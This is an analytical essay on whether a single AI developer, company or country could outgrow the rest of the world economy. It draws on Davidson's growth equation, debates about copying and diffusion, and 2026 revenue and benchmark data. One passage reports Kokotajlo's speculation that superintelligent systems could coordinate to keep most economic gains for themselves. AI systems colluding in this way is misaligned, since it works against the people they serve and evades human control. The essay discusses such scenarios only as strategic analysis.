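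The project in a basement is now the least plausible part of the scenario. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, a pace that amounts to about three-million-fold over ten years. Computing is now expensive and scarce, which also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that plenty of fast hardware would already exist when someone found the right theory. An AI that broke into millions of home computers would gain less than he imagined, because training a large model requires powerful chips that can exchange data very quickly.

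A single project could still win despite the high cost of training, but it would have to belong to one of the largest companies, or to a state that took one over, rather than to a small team. Such a company or state would also start fewer doublings behind the rest of the world than a small team would.

As Hanson and Christiano would have predicted, the leading developers mostly sell access to their models, because they need the revenue and investment to train the next ones. This lets customers use much of what the models can do, but the developers keep much of what they know about making them. Customers can't see how a model works or build another one. Developers can also use their newest models internally before anyone else gets them.

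Theft could spread that knowledge faster than Hanson's argument requires. Bostrom thought that even a rival closely monitoring the leader might need months to change its approach. A commenter asked why the rival couldn't just run the leader's code. A thief who had a large trained model and enough chips could run it without repeating the research, but would need more knowledge and computing power to improve it.

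People who worry about AI now rely less on a local explosion than they did in 2008. Hanson said in 2019 that more of them seemed to have moved away from the idea, although he still gave it some chance. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a reviewer, Collier, who complained that the book gives the intelligence explosion only two sentences in the introduction. She called the idea probably the most controversial premise among people who take superintelligence seriously. The short treatment matters less if the danger comes from what superintelligent AI would do, since several projects could build such systems at about the same time.

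Whether one project gets there alone still greatly affects who would hold power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for a leader to pull away, if the others could also use that AI to do AI research. A developer that sold access to a good assistant but kept a much better AI researcher for itself could still outgrow its customers, even if they all became more productive.

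## Would accelerating growth let the leader pull away?

A large country is much closer than any AI company to outproducing the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it is only 1.6 doublings behind everyone else combined, and its government can restrict what its firms sell abroad. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that if AI makes growth accelerate, a large country that leads in AI could end up producing more than 99% of world output. That would be a way to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the post speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

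### Two economies on the same curve

When all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson expects growth to accelerate instead once AI can do physical as well as cognitive work, though he notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. To show what one would do to countries' shares, he uses the same hyperbolic equation as the doomsday forecast:

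Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy that is 50% larger grows 50% faster.

Take two economies of 60 and 40 that neither trade nor copy each other. Turning the equation upside down gives

1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt.

Because kt is the same for both, the difference between 1/follower and 1/leader stays at 1/40 − 1/60 = 1/120. To have 90% of output, the leader must be nine times the follower's size. This happens when the leader has grown 16-fold, to 960, and the follower 2.7-fold, to 107. When the leader's formula reaches infinity, 1/leader is zero, so the follower is only at 120.

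The table adds dates by assuming that the leader starts out growing at 3% a year.

| Years from the start | Leader | Follower | Leader's share | Leader's doubling time | Follower's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 23 years | 35 years |
| 25 | 240 | 80 | 75% | 6 years | 17 years |
| 31 | 960 | 107 | 90% | 17 months | 13 years |
| 33 | 11,760 | 119 | 99% | 6 weeks | 12 years |

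The follower's output nearly triples in 33 years, and its growth keeps speeding up. It still loses share because the leader's growth speeds up far more, mostly in the last few years of that period.

Davidson makes the same point in a footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* by measuring the lead in years. A country that is 50% larger than its rival is 14 years ahead if both grow at 3%. If it keeps that lead until output doubles every two years, it will be 128 times as large as its rival. This assumes that growth holds that pace for at least 14 years. In the equation, growth keeps accelerating, so the leader in the table reaches 99% only when it is doubling every six weeks.

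The equation also assumes a much stronger link between size and growth than Roodman estimated. With his B of 0.55 instead of 1, a leader that starts with a 60% share has to grow 59-fold to reach 90%, and the follower grows almost tenfold in the meantime. The gap still widens, but reaching 90% takes much more growth, which may run into physical limits first.

### Why the leader needs more than half

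Countries that trade use each other's machines, materials and ideas, so Davidson thinks their growth rate would depend on the size of the whole trading bloc rather than each country. If the United States has 25% of world output and stops trading, the other 75% can carry on as one economy and outgrow it. In the equation, American output would have risen by only half when the rest of the world's became infinite. To outgrow everyone else without trading, a country would therefore have to start with more than 50% of world output.

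That threshold depends on the other countries trading with each other. If the remaining 75% were split among five closed economies with 15% each, the United States would outgrow every one of them. But countries that saw one rival trying to outgrow them all would have a strong reason to keep trading with each other, so Davidson's assumption seems safer.

He doubts that the United States could use clever trade deals to raise its share from 25% to a majority, which it hasn't managed in the last hundred years. Its share would shrink towards zero if the talks failed, so it would be in a weak bargaining position, and the obvious fair bargain would keep everybody's share constant.

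He relies instead on a lead in AI, and uses Britain's eightfold rise in its share of world output as a precedent. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If it gained as much on the rest of the world as Britain did, that ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the American share would be about 70%. China produces about 20% of world output, so its ratio would go from 1:4 to 8:4, and its share would be two-thirds.

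America would need only a threefold gain, not an eightfold one, to reach half of world output. But Britain may be a poor guide even to that, because a country that produces a quarter of world output has to find many more of its customers at home than one that produces 1% and can grow by selling to the rest of the world. Britain's gain also took centuries, and its neighbours later caught up.

A leader could also pull away by growing faster than everyone else for a while. Situational Awareness predicts that growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that the leaders' GDP would "trounce" that of countries behind them within a decade at most. If American output grew by 30% a year and everyone else's by 3%, the American share would rise from 25% to 77% in ten years. Growth wouldn't have to accelerate after the initial jump, but the rest of the world would have to go ten years without learning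 how America achieved it.

A bloc of countries could start with a majority of world output. Davidson puts the United States at 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. Together they produce 50.5%, and the size of the majority matters a great deal.

| Leader's starting share | Leader's growth before it reaches 90% | Everyone else's growth by then |
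|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 396-fold | 45-fold |
| 55% | 36-fold | 5-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 72% | 5-fold | 1.5-fold |

Starting with a bare majority, the bloc would reach 90% of world output only after that output had grown more than 200-fold. On Erdil and Besiroglu's rough figures, the world could run out of habitable land after 67-fold growth, when the bloc would have only about 75%. So although any share above half is enough to pull away in the equation, in practice a leader would want a good deal more.

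### The price of going it alone

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. An isolated United States would have to rediscover much of what both companies know.

Davidson accepts that this would be expensive but doesn't think it would stop a determined leader. Suppose America already has more than half of world output and ending trade cuts every country's output to a third. America would still have more than half and could still outgrow the rest. Because it could withstand a breakdown in talks, it might get other countries to accept a deal that avoids the losses but preserves its lead. Davidson finds it especially plausible that America could instead withdraw from trade gradually, so that its growth slows but its output never falls. He adds that a few weeks of slower growth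 would be worth accepting for economic dominance.

How long the leader would take to recover from cutting off trade depends on how fast the economy is growing when trade stops. In Davidson's equation, an economy that shrinks to a third of its size also grows a third as fast. It would need 67 years to get back to its old size if it had been growing at 3% a year, about three years if it had been doubling every year, and about three weeks if it had been doubling every week. The leader would therefore recover within weeks only if growth was already extremely fast, and by then the rest of the world would have had years to learn from it.

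The losses might not be equal either. If the economy of 60 shrinks to a third and the economy of 40 only to a half, both end up at 20 and the lead is gone. The side that makes the parts hardest to replace would lose least. Many of those parts now come from American allies, so the problem is much smaller for an American-led bloc than for America alone.

### How much copying would close the gap

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that the leader has to make discoveries, while everyone behind it can copy them, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek recently built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made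 such systems much easier to reproduce.

A leader that wanted to stop this would have a lot to guard against. Customers can train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use. Spies and hackers are hard to keep out, and anyone who gets hold of a robot or a chip can take it apart to study how it works.

Davidson doesn't estimate how much copying a follower would need to keep pace with the leader, but we can adapt his equation to get a rough idea. Output in the equation stands for everything that makes an economy grow. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and the follower has 40%, and the follower can use a third of the leader's output as if it were its own, while the leader gets nothing in return. The follower then has its own 40 plus 20 from the leader, so it grows as fast as the leader and their shares don't change. If it can use more than a third, it catches up. The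 follower would need to use 61% of the output of a leader with 72% of the world total, but only 2% of the output of a bloc with 50.5%. A leader with a large majority could therefore pull away despite a lot of copying, but even a little would stop the existing alliance from doing so.

The leader's own firms would cause much of the leakage. If an American firm sells a new technology to a German one, both gain, but the rest of the world also learns something about how to make it. That lowers America's share of future output, which neither firm has a reason to care about. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales or make foreign buyers pay for what their countries learn. Doing so would make Americans poorer for a time and shut out other democracies, and Davidson expects many people to object. He thinks such restrictions could still happen if a small group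 seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or if America and its allies extended their present controls on AI chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Without such an effort, he expects most new factories to be outside the United States, even if it has a big lead in AGI. AI that designs machines is most valuable when it works with people who can build them, and most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries. American AI systems would end up teaching German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany.

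Outgrowing the world could therefore mean gaining a larger share of its output or a larger share of its wealth. GDP counts production where it takes place, so robots made in Germany add to German GDP, and the German government can tax them. But if a single American company controlled the AI, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the profit. America could then own much of the world's new wealth while its share of world output hardly rose. If several AI companies competed, Davidson thinks the German firms might keep most of the gains.

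In the comments under the post, Daniel Kokotajlo called this unlikely. He expected there to be few AI companies, and thought superintelligent systems would be able to coordinate to keep most of the gains for themselves. He compared the situation to 1500, when most of the world's labour and raw materials were outside Europe and several European powers competed for them, yet Africans, Americans and Asians did not end up with most of the gains. Conquest explains much of that, so the comparison is less useful for purely peaceful trade, but Davidson agreed that it was chilling.

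Some countries would fall behind even if nobody withheld anything from them. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* points out that a robot costing $50,000 a year saves an employer money in Seattle, where a worker costs $65,000, but loses money in Lilongwe, where a worker costs $2,000. If the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where machines cost ten times as much relative to wages will automate about ten years later. In the post's main scenario, rich economies automate over 15 years and poor ones follow ten years behind. After 25 years, average income in developing countries other than China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

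That would be an enormous loss for 5.4 billion people, but it would do little to help one country outgrow the rest. Those countries produce about $4,200 per person a year, or $23 trillion in total, less than a fifth of world output. If all of it disappeared, America's share would rise from 25% to about 31%. A leader mainly has to outgrow China and the other rich countries, which are much better at copying.

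### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that copying might be too slow to matter. He started from Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then.

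Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much, because people in companies and governments would still be doing them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but still took four more years to build its own bomb. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world, even in Christiano's relatively gradual future.

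A few months later, Kokotajlo realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). If all projects keep their discoveries secret, and a project with more ideas finds new ones faster, the leader's lead in ideas grows, but the follower still reaches each point the same number of months later. He compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between the cars increases as they accelerate, but they are still three seconds apart on the motorway.

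Now suppose the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, which helps the follower equally. As public research speeds up, the follower needs less and less time to reach the leader's current level, so the lead in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up tenfold would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one at today's pace. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought an advantage that large was possible if one company did, say, 30% of the research that mattered.

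His correction applies to Davidson's equation. Two economies on the same hyperbolic curve stay the same number of years apart, just as the cars stay three seconds apart, so the equation describes a world in which everyone keeps everything secret.

But Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about diffusion. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he wrote that if China were making progress at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to reverse-engineer a Chinese product, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because copiers have clues that inventors lack.

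Davidson had been imagining that America gets superintelligence first, China is six months behind, and Europe buys AI from both. Kokotajlo had been imagining that nobody else has anything comparable to the leader's AI for months or years. At 100 times the normal speed, six months is worth 50 years of progress. Davidson conceded that a six-month lead in a very fast software intelligence explosion might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers who each think four times as fast. Germany might then be unable to copy American products with Chinese AI. But he expected the software explosion to end eventually, after which Germany would have AI about as good as America's. If building up industry still took many years, Germany could catch up. Kokotajlo thought the leader would already have most of the world's useful industry by then.

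Which of them is right depends on whether the leader's factories can multiply many times over before its rivals get similar AI. If technology spreads freely, growth can accelerate in every country without changing their shares of world output. If it doesn't spread, a steady difference in growth rates is enough to give one country most of world output, even without acceleration. Davidson's result therefore depends much more on keeping technology from rivals than on the shape of the growth curve. He similarly thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion.

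### Keeping the winners together

Even a bloc that could keep its technology to itself might hesitate to outgrow everyone else. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of world output. Any 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that no group ever tries to outgrow the rest.

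He gives four reasons why this might not stop them. People take such risks when they stage a coup, which makes the next coup more likely. A shared ideology such as democracy may hold the winners together. They might use AI to make binding promises never to split. And if the winner is a single country, its government can prevent half the economy from breaking away. He finds shared ideology and government power the most convincing.

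Government power is a good answer for a single country, but the worry is harder to dismiss for an American-led bloc, which Davidson considers the most likely winner. America has almost exactly half of the bloc's output, so it would need only a small additional gain to outgrow its allies. That gives them a reason not to help it shut everyone else out. One commenter doubted that government power would be enough even in a single country. If a small elite owned nearly all the AI, and the government depended on a population that had become relatively poor, it isn't clear how the government could hold the country together.

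### Energy and territory in space

A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson suggests that an economy that collected all of the sun's energy could grow by a factor of a billion, if it didn't run out of raw materials first. A country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have more than 99.9% of all resources.

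This alone doesn't explain how a country gets ahead. If America has 60% of world output, it might be able to claim only 60% of the resources in space, which would leave its share unchanged. Other countries would have good reason to resist a larger claim. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

The size of that first-mover advantage depends on how fast equipment in space could copy itself. Suppose two equally capable countries send up self-copying factories six months apart. The first country will have 59% of the factories if their number doubles every year, and 98% if it doubles every month. A winner-takes-all race therefore requires the same very short doubling times that would already have made the leader dominant on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also forbids countries to claim territory in space, so a country that did this could hardly say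 it had respected international norms.

Space could do more to make an existing lead permanent. A leader with 90% of world output would normally lose its advantage eventually, because it would reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system by then, it would still have nine times as much energy and material as everyone else combined, even after their technology matched its own.

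### One company against $400 trillion of capital

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could pull away, and finds this unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research first, then using its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

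The leading company would still need factories, power stations and machines, which other people own. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, four times its yearly output of $100 trillion. He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and then has nine months before a rival develops similar AI. To own more than everyone else by then, the company would have to double its capital about once a month, because nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. At the one-year doubling time he expects soon after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, so he bet against it overtaking everyone else.

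Davidson later decided that he had started the comparison too early, at the moment when the company first has AGI. He had chosen that moment because people learn to make better machines by making more of them. Once the rest of the world had AGI too, it would produce more capital in its next doubling than the company had ever produced, and would therefore overtake the company in technology. But an AI that had gone through a software intelligence explosion might learn much more from each machine it made, and the company would also have had more time to experiment with robots. He therefore thought the comparison should start when the software explosion ends, and he found monthly doublings easier to imagine by then.

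He also reduced the head start. His most plausible scenario had a lead of about six months, about $250 billion of capital, and doubling times that start at about one month and then shorten. The shortening matters most. With a constant one-month doubling time, $250 billion becomes $16 trillion in six months, or 4% of the world's capital. If the doubling time shortens steadily, halving with every three doublings, the company passes $400 trillion in about four months. Davidson still said he would bet against the company, but less confidently than before.

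Kokotajlo thought a company could outgrow the rest of the world, and so could a small country such as Israel. He conceded that Israel would probably lose a lead to the United States if it had only a twentieth of the world's AI computing and America had more than ten times as much. He therefore assumed that America still needed six months to reach superintelligence. Israel could then sell drugs, software and entertainment to the rest of the world, spend the income on minerals, and convert its factories to make advanced robots. Davidson asked why the country would win rather than the company. He argued that unless the company merged with the government, it would trade with foreign firms at least as readily as with Israeli ones, so Israel would outgrow the world only if the company did so by itself.

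Davidson also thought that existing firms such as ASML could slow down a company with superintelligence. The company would want ASML's machines and experience, but ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and sell to the runner-up. Kokotajlo replied that the company could steal ASML's data, buy the firm, or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson expected the theft to fail, because such firms keep much of what they know on offline computers and in their employees' heads, and he expected replacing ASML to take many months even with its suppliers' help. But he agreed that ASML would lose its bargaining power if the company could keep rivals from ever catching up, and he called sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

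Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AI could build something like self-copying nanotechnology within three months at between 5% and 50%. Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. If that happened, most of the obstacles in this debate would disappear, because the company would hardly need anyone else's factories. However, this part of the scenario has the least evidence behind it.

### Rivals who could intervene

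Davidson deliberately left out war and nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told him this was a serious omission. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, but America can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy similarly called nuclear deterrence a key check on what technologically powerful states can impose on weaker ones.

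Davidson accepted the criticism and gave two replies. A country that controlled nearly everything in space would determine humanity's long-term future even if Russia and North Korea stayed independent on Earth. It would also eventually have technology good enough to disable their weapons. Pimpale (2026) also warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine deterrence. *Situational Awareness* describes how better sensors might find submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles, and factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile. Nobody has shown that any of this would work reliably, and a leader would need to be nearly certain that it would before relying on it.

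Rivals could also act before the lead became large. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a claim by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will use cyberattacks or even missiles against a rival's data centres to stop it from developing superintelligence first. If the claim is right, a country that tried to outgrow the rest of the world without aggression could still provoke a war.

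The time rivals would have to respond depends on the leader's doubling time. In the example with economies of 60 and 40, the leader takes 25 years to get from 60% to 75% of world output, which gives rivals ample time to notice and respond. The company in Davidson's appendix would have to overtake the world within months. Few foreign governments could respond that quickly, but the company's own government could send inspectors or soldiers to its data centres and factories within a day.

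## How uneven AI growth is now among developers, firms and countries

Governments need to notice a runaway company before they can respond to it, and data on the AI industry should reveal one earlier than world output figures, which would show it very late. If one developer were pulling away, its models would stay ahead of rivals' models for longer and longer, and it would have less reason to sell its best ones. If growth were shared, different developers would keep taking the lead, copies would appear within months, and competition would pass much of the gain on to customers. Most of the data up to November 2026 suggest that growth is shared among a few very large developers, but they could miss a lead that a developer kept to itself.

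### Revenue that doubles in months

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent sales projected over a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It had passed $30 billion by April 2026, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). Reuters, citing an unnamed source, put it above $65 billion at the end of July. The company's filing for its stock-market listing gave about $81 billion for 31 October, as Ehsan reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

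Anthropic calculates this number by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times a month of subscription fees. One busy month can therefore raise it a lot, and nobody outside the company has verified it. Reported revenue is more reliable. Big Technology's *Eight Thoughts On Anthropic's IPO (And What Comes Next)* gives revenue of $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* gives $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $17 billion for the third.

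OpenAI's recent figures come mostly from anonymous sources. One told Bloomberg that third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, reprinted in Hindustan Times, 2026). Reuters couldn't immediately verify that report, but its own source had also given $50 billion for September (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, The Standard).

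| What is growing | Period | From and to | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, run rate | End of 2025 to end of July 2026 | $9 billion to $65 billion | 2.5 months |
| Anthropic, run rate | End of July to end of October 2026 | $65 billion to $81 billion | 9 months |
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | First to second quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | Second to third quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion to $17 billion | 5.4 months |
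| OpenAI, run rate | June 2025 to September 2026 | $10 billion to $50 billion | 6.5 months |
| OpenAI, run rate | End of September to end of November 2026 | $50 billion throughout | no growth |
| World output | recent years | | about 20 years |

Even at its slower third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue was growing more than 40 times as fast as the world economy. Its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualised. By the overtaking formula, a company of that size would pass everyone else's combined output in about two years at the second-quarter pace and five years at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic expects much slower growth. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives its 2028 revenue target as $190–200 billion. To meet that target, revenue would have to double about every 15 months, and at that pace the company would need 14 years to overtake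 the rest of the world.

Anthropic's revenue also overstates what it adds to world output. In the third quarter, the company earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing, so computing cost about 59 cents per dollar of sales. That leaves at most $28 billion a year of value added, about 12 doublings behind the rest of the world rather than 11.

Growth this fast is as consistent with shared growth as with a local explosion, because Anthropic earns its revenue by letting other people use its models. The change in rank between the two companies is more informative, because it shows that OpenAI's lead in 2025 was not the start of a runaway lead. OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic that year, but Anthropic earned about 70% more than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, although the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

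Customers seem to move quickly when a better product appears. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, and the Wall Street Journal's sources blamed much of the later stall on a lacklustre response to GPT-6.2. When switching is this easy, a slightly better model can sell far more than its rivals, but that lead is hard to keep.

### Why such rates fall as a company grows

A young company can double its sales by finding twice as many customers. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose 12.5-fold in the year to September 2026, from about 950 to 11,900, nearly matching the 12.3-fold rise in quarterly revenue. But more than half of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, were already paying that much, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), so the number of Fortune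 500 companies doing so can't double again. Further growth has to come from smaller or foreign firms, or from existing customers spending more.

Customers' income eventually limits how much an AI company can sell. If Anthropic kept growing as it did from the end of 2025 to October 2026, when its revenue run rate rose ninefold in ten months, it would be selling $16 trillion a year by October 2028, about half of American output. Businesses could spend that much on AI only if it had already taken over a large part of what they now pay people to do, or had made the whole economy much bigger. So an AI company that grows by selling can't grow faster than its customers for long, and its growth would show up in their output. A project that used its AI only to improve its own software would not face this limit, which is one reason revenue is a poor test for a local explosion.

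Computing power is a nearer limit on a developer's growth. New AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*). A developer whose sales double every three months has to take chips from others, earn more from each chip or make its models cheaper to run. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it had to buy much of its extra computing on short contracts, which cost considerably more than its long-term ones.

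Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Quarterly revenue rose by $6.9 billion (144%) in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion (47%) in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but growth would have been only about 52% without them, so they explain little of the slowdown.

The next forecast of a slowdown could still be wrong. In October 2025, when Anthropic's run rate was almost $7 billion, its best case for the end of 2026 was $26 billion, according to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025). Its run rate passed $26 billion by April 2026 and was three times that by October. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic now warns that growth in the run rate will slow, perhaps sharply. Companies have to warn investors of such risks in these filings, so the warning is weaker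 evidence than the third-quarter figures.

### A lead that lasts about seven weeks

A developer's sales can grow quickly even when its models are no better than its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in early 2026, although none of its models had led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with a score of 161, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani.

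Leads on the index have become much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, by Epoch AI's count. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. AI took on a growing part of AI research during that period. If this had already let one laboratory pull ahead of the others, its models should have stayed on top for longer.

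The top-ranked model kept changing in the autumn. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. This was above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra, and it is the strongest sign so far that the lead might be widening. But Google and OpenAI both released new flagship models within ten days of it, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so the gap between Fable 5.2 and Argon overstates Anthropic's lead at the end of the month. On a different index, from Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 took the lead from one of Google's new models, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

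Counting changes of lead can make developers look more or less evenly matched than they are. The median is for models, not companies, so some of the turnover may come from developers replacing their own best model. Release dates also affect the count. If three laboratories were always equally good and took turns releasing a model every seven weeks, the public lead would change every seven weeks, although no laboratory was ever ahead. The same pattern could appear if one laboratory was always two months ahead in private but took longer to release its models. The count therefore shows only that no developer has kept a long lead in what it sells.

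The lag between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best closed models is a more direct measure of diffusion. Since January 2026 it has averaged four months, or eight points on Epoch's index (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Epoch AI had found a lag of three months in October 2025. The increase could be the start of a trend or the result of a single badly timed release.

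The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where the best open model in October matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Even so, the open model GLM 5.3 used security patches that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. An ability with military uses had become available to almost anyone with a little money, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting monopoly.

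At the world economy's present doubling time, a country four months behind the leader would be only about 1% smaller, but if economies doubled every month, the leader would be 16 times as large. The present lag would have to become much shorter to remain harmless in a very fast takeoff, and there is no sign in the recent data that it is shrinking.

### What public scores miss

Public indexes cannot include models that developers use only internally. If a laboratory's researchers use a new model for three months before its release, open models that look four months behind are seven months behind the laboratory's newest model. Other closed laboratories may be doing the same, in which case their private models are still about level. A hidden lead over the public is therefore more plausible than a hidden lead over other leading developers, who also hire each other's staff and buy similar chips.

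Developers also sell some models only to customers they have checked. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so customers without access to it lose little in ordinary work. The restrictions still give a few organisations an advantage in attack and defence, which a small group could use to gain power without producing more than anyone else.

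The most important hidden advantage would be in AI research. Ord warns that self-improvement could widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI does more of their research than it did a year ago. But Anthropic's engineers estimated how much more productive they had become, while OpenAI measured how much of its research computing went to coding AI. Because these are different quantities and each company measured itself, we can't tell from the reports which company is ahead or whether its lead is growing.

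If automated research were helping one developer far more than the others, its lead in months should be getting longer. A growing gap in index points would not be enough to show this, because Kokotajlo's two cars also get further apart as they speed up, even though they stay three seconds apart. Judging by public models, leads among the top laboratories are not clearly getting longer. This fits Hanson's expectation that AI would help several developers at once, but it also fits the possibility that the help has so far been too small to affect the race.

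Outsiders may soon find it harder to check whether one developer is ahead of the others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) tested publicly available models and titled their November report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. If those models are already difficult to measure, an outside test is unlikely to detect a lead that exists only inside a company, unless the company lets the testers in.

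### Who has the chips and the money

Computing power is much more concentrated than the ability to build good models. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output.

The United States' 72% share of AI chips is the strongest evidence here for uneven growth between countries. Its share of world output is far below the half that a country needs to outgrow everyone else under Davidson's equation. But if computers came to do most of the world's work, a country's share of output might move towards its share of computing. However, much of the computing in American data centres serves customers abroad, and the 72% share depends on the chip trade that the United States would have to give up.

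Chinese developers have also done better than their share of chips would suggest. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead its index since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind and never less than four. The United States has seven times as much computing capacity as China, a gap of nearly three doublings. If capacity in both countries doubled every nine months, China would be about two years behind. The shorter lag in models suggests that copying, more efficient methods or rented computers abroad have made up much of the difference. Diffusion of this kind would prevent the leader from pulling away, though China might find it harder to keep up if AI research came to depend mainly on how many AI systems a country could run as researchers.

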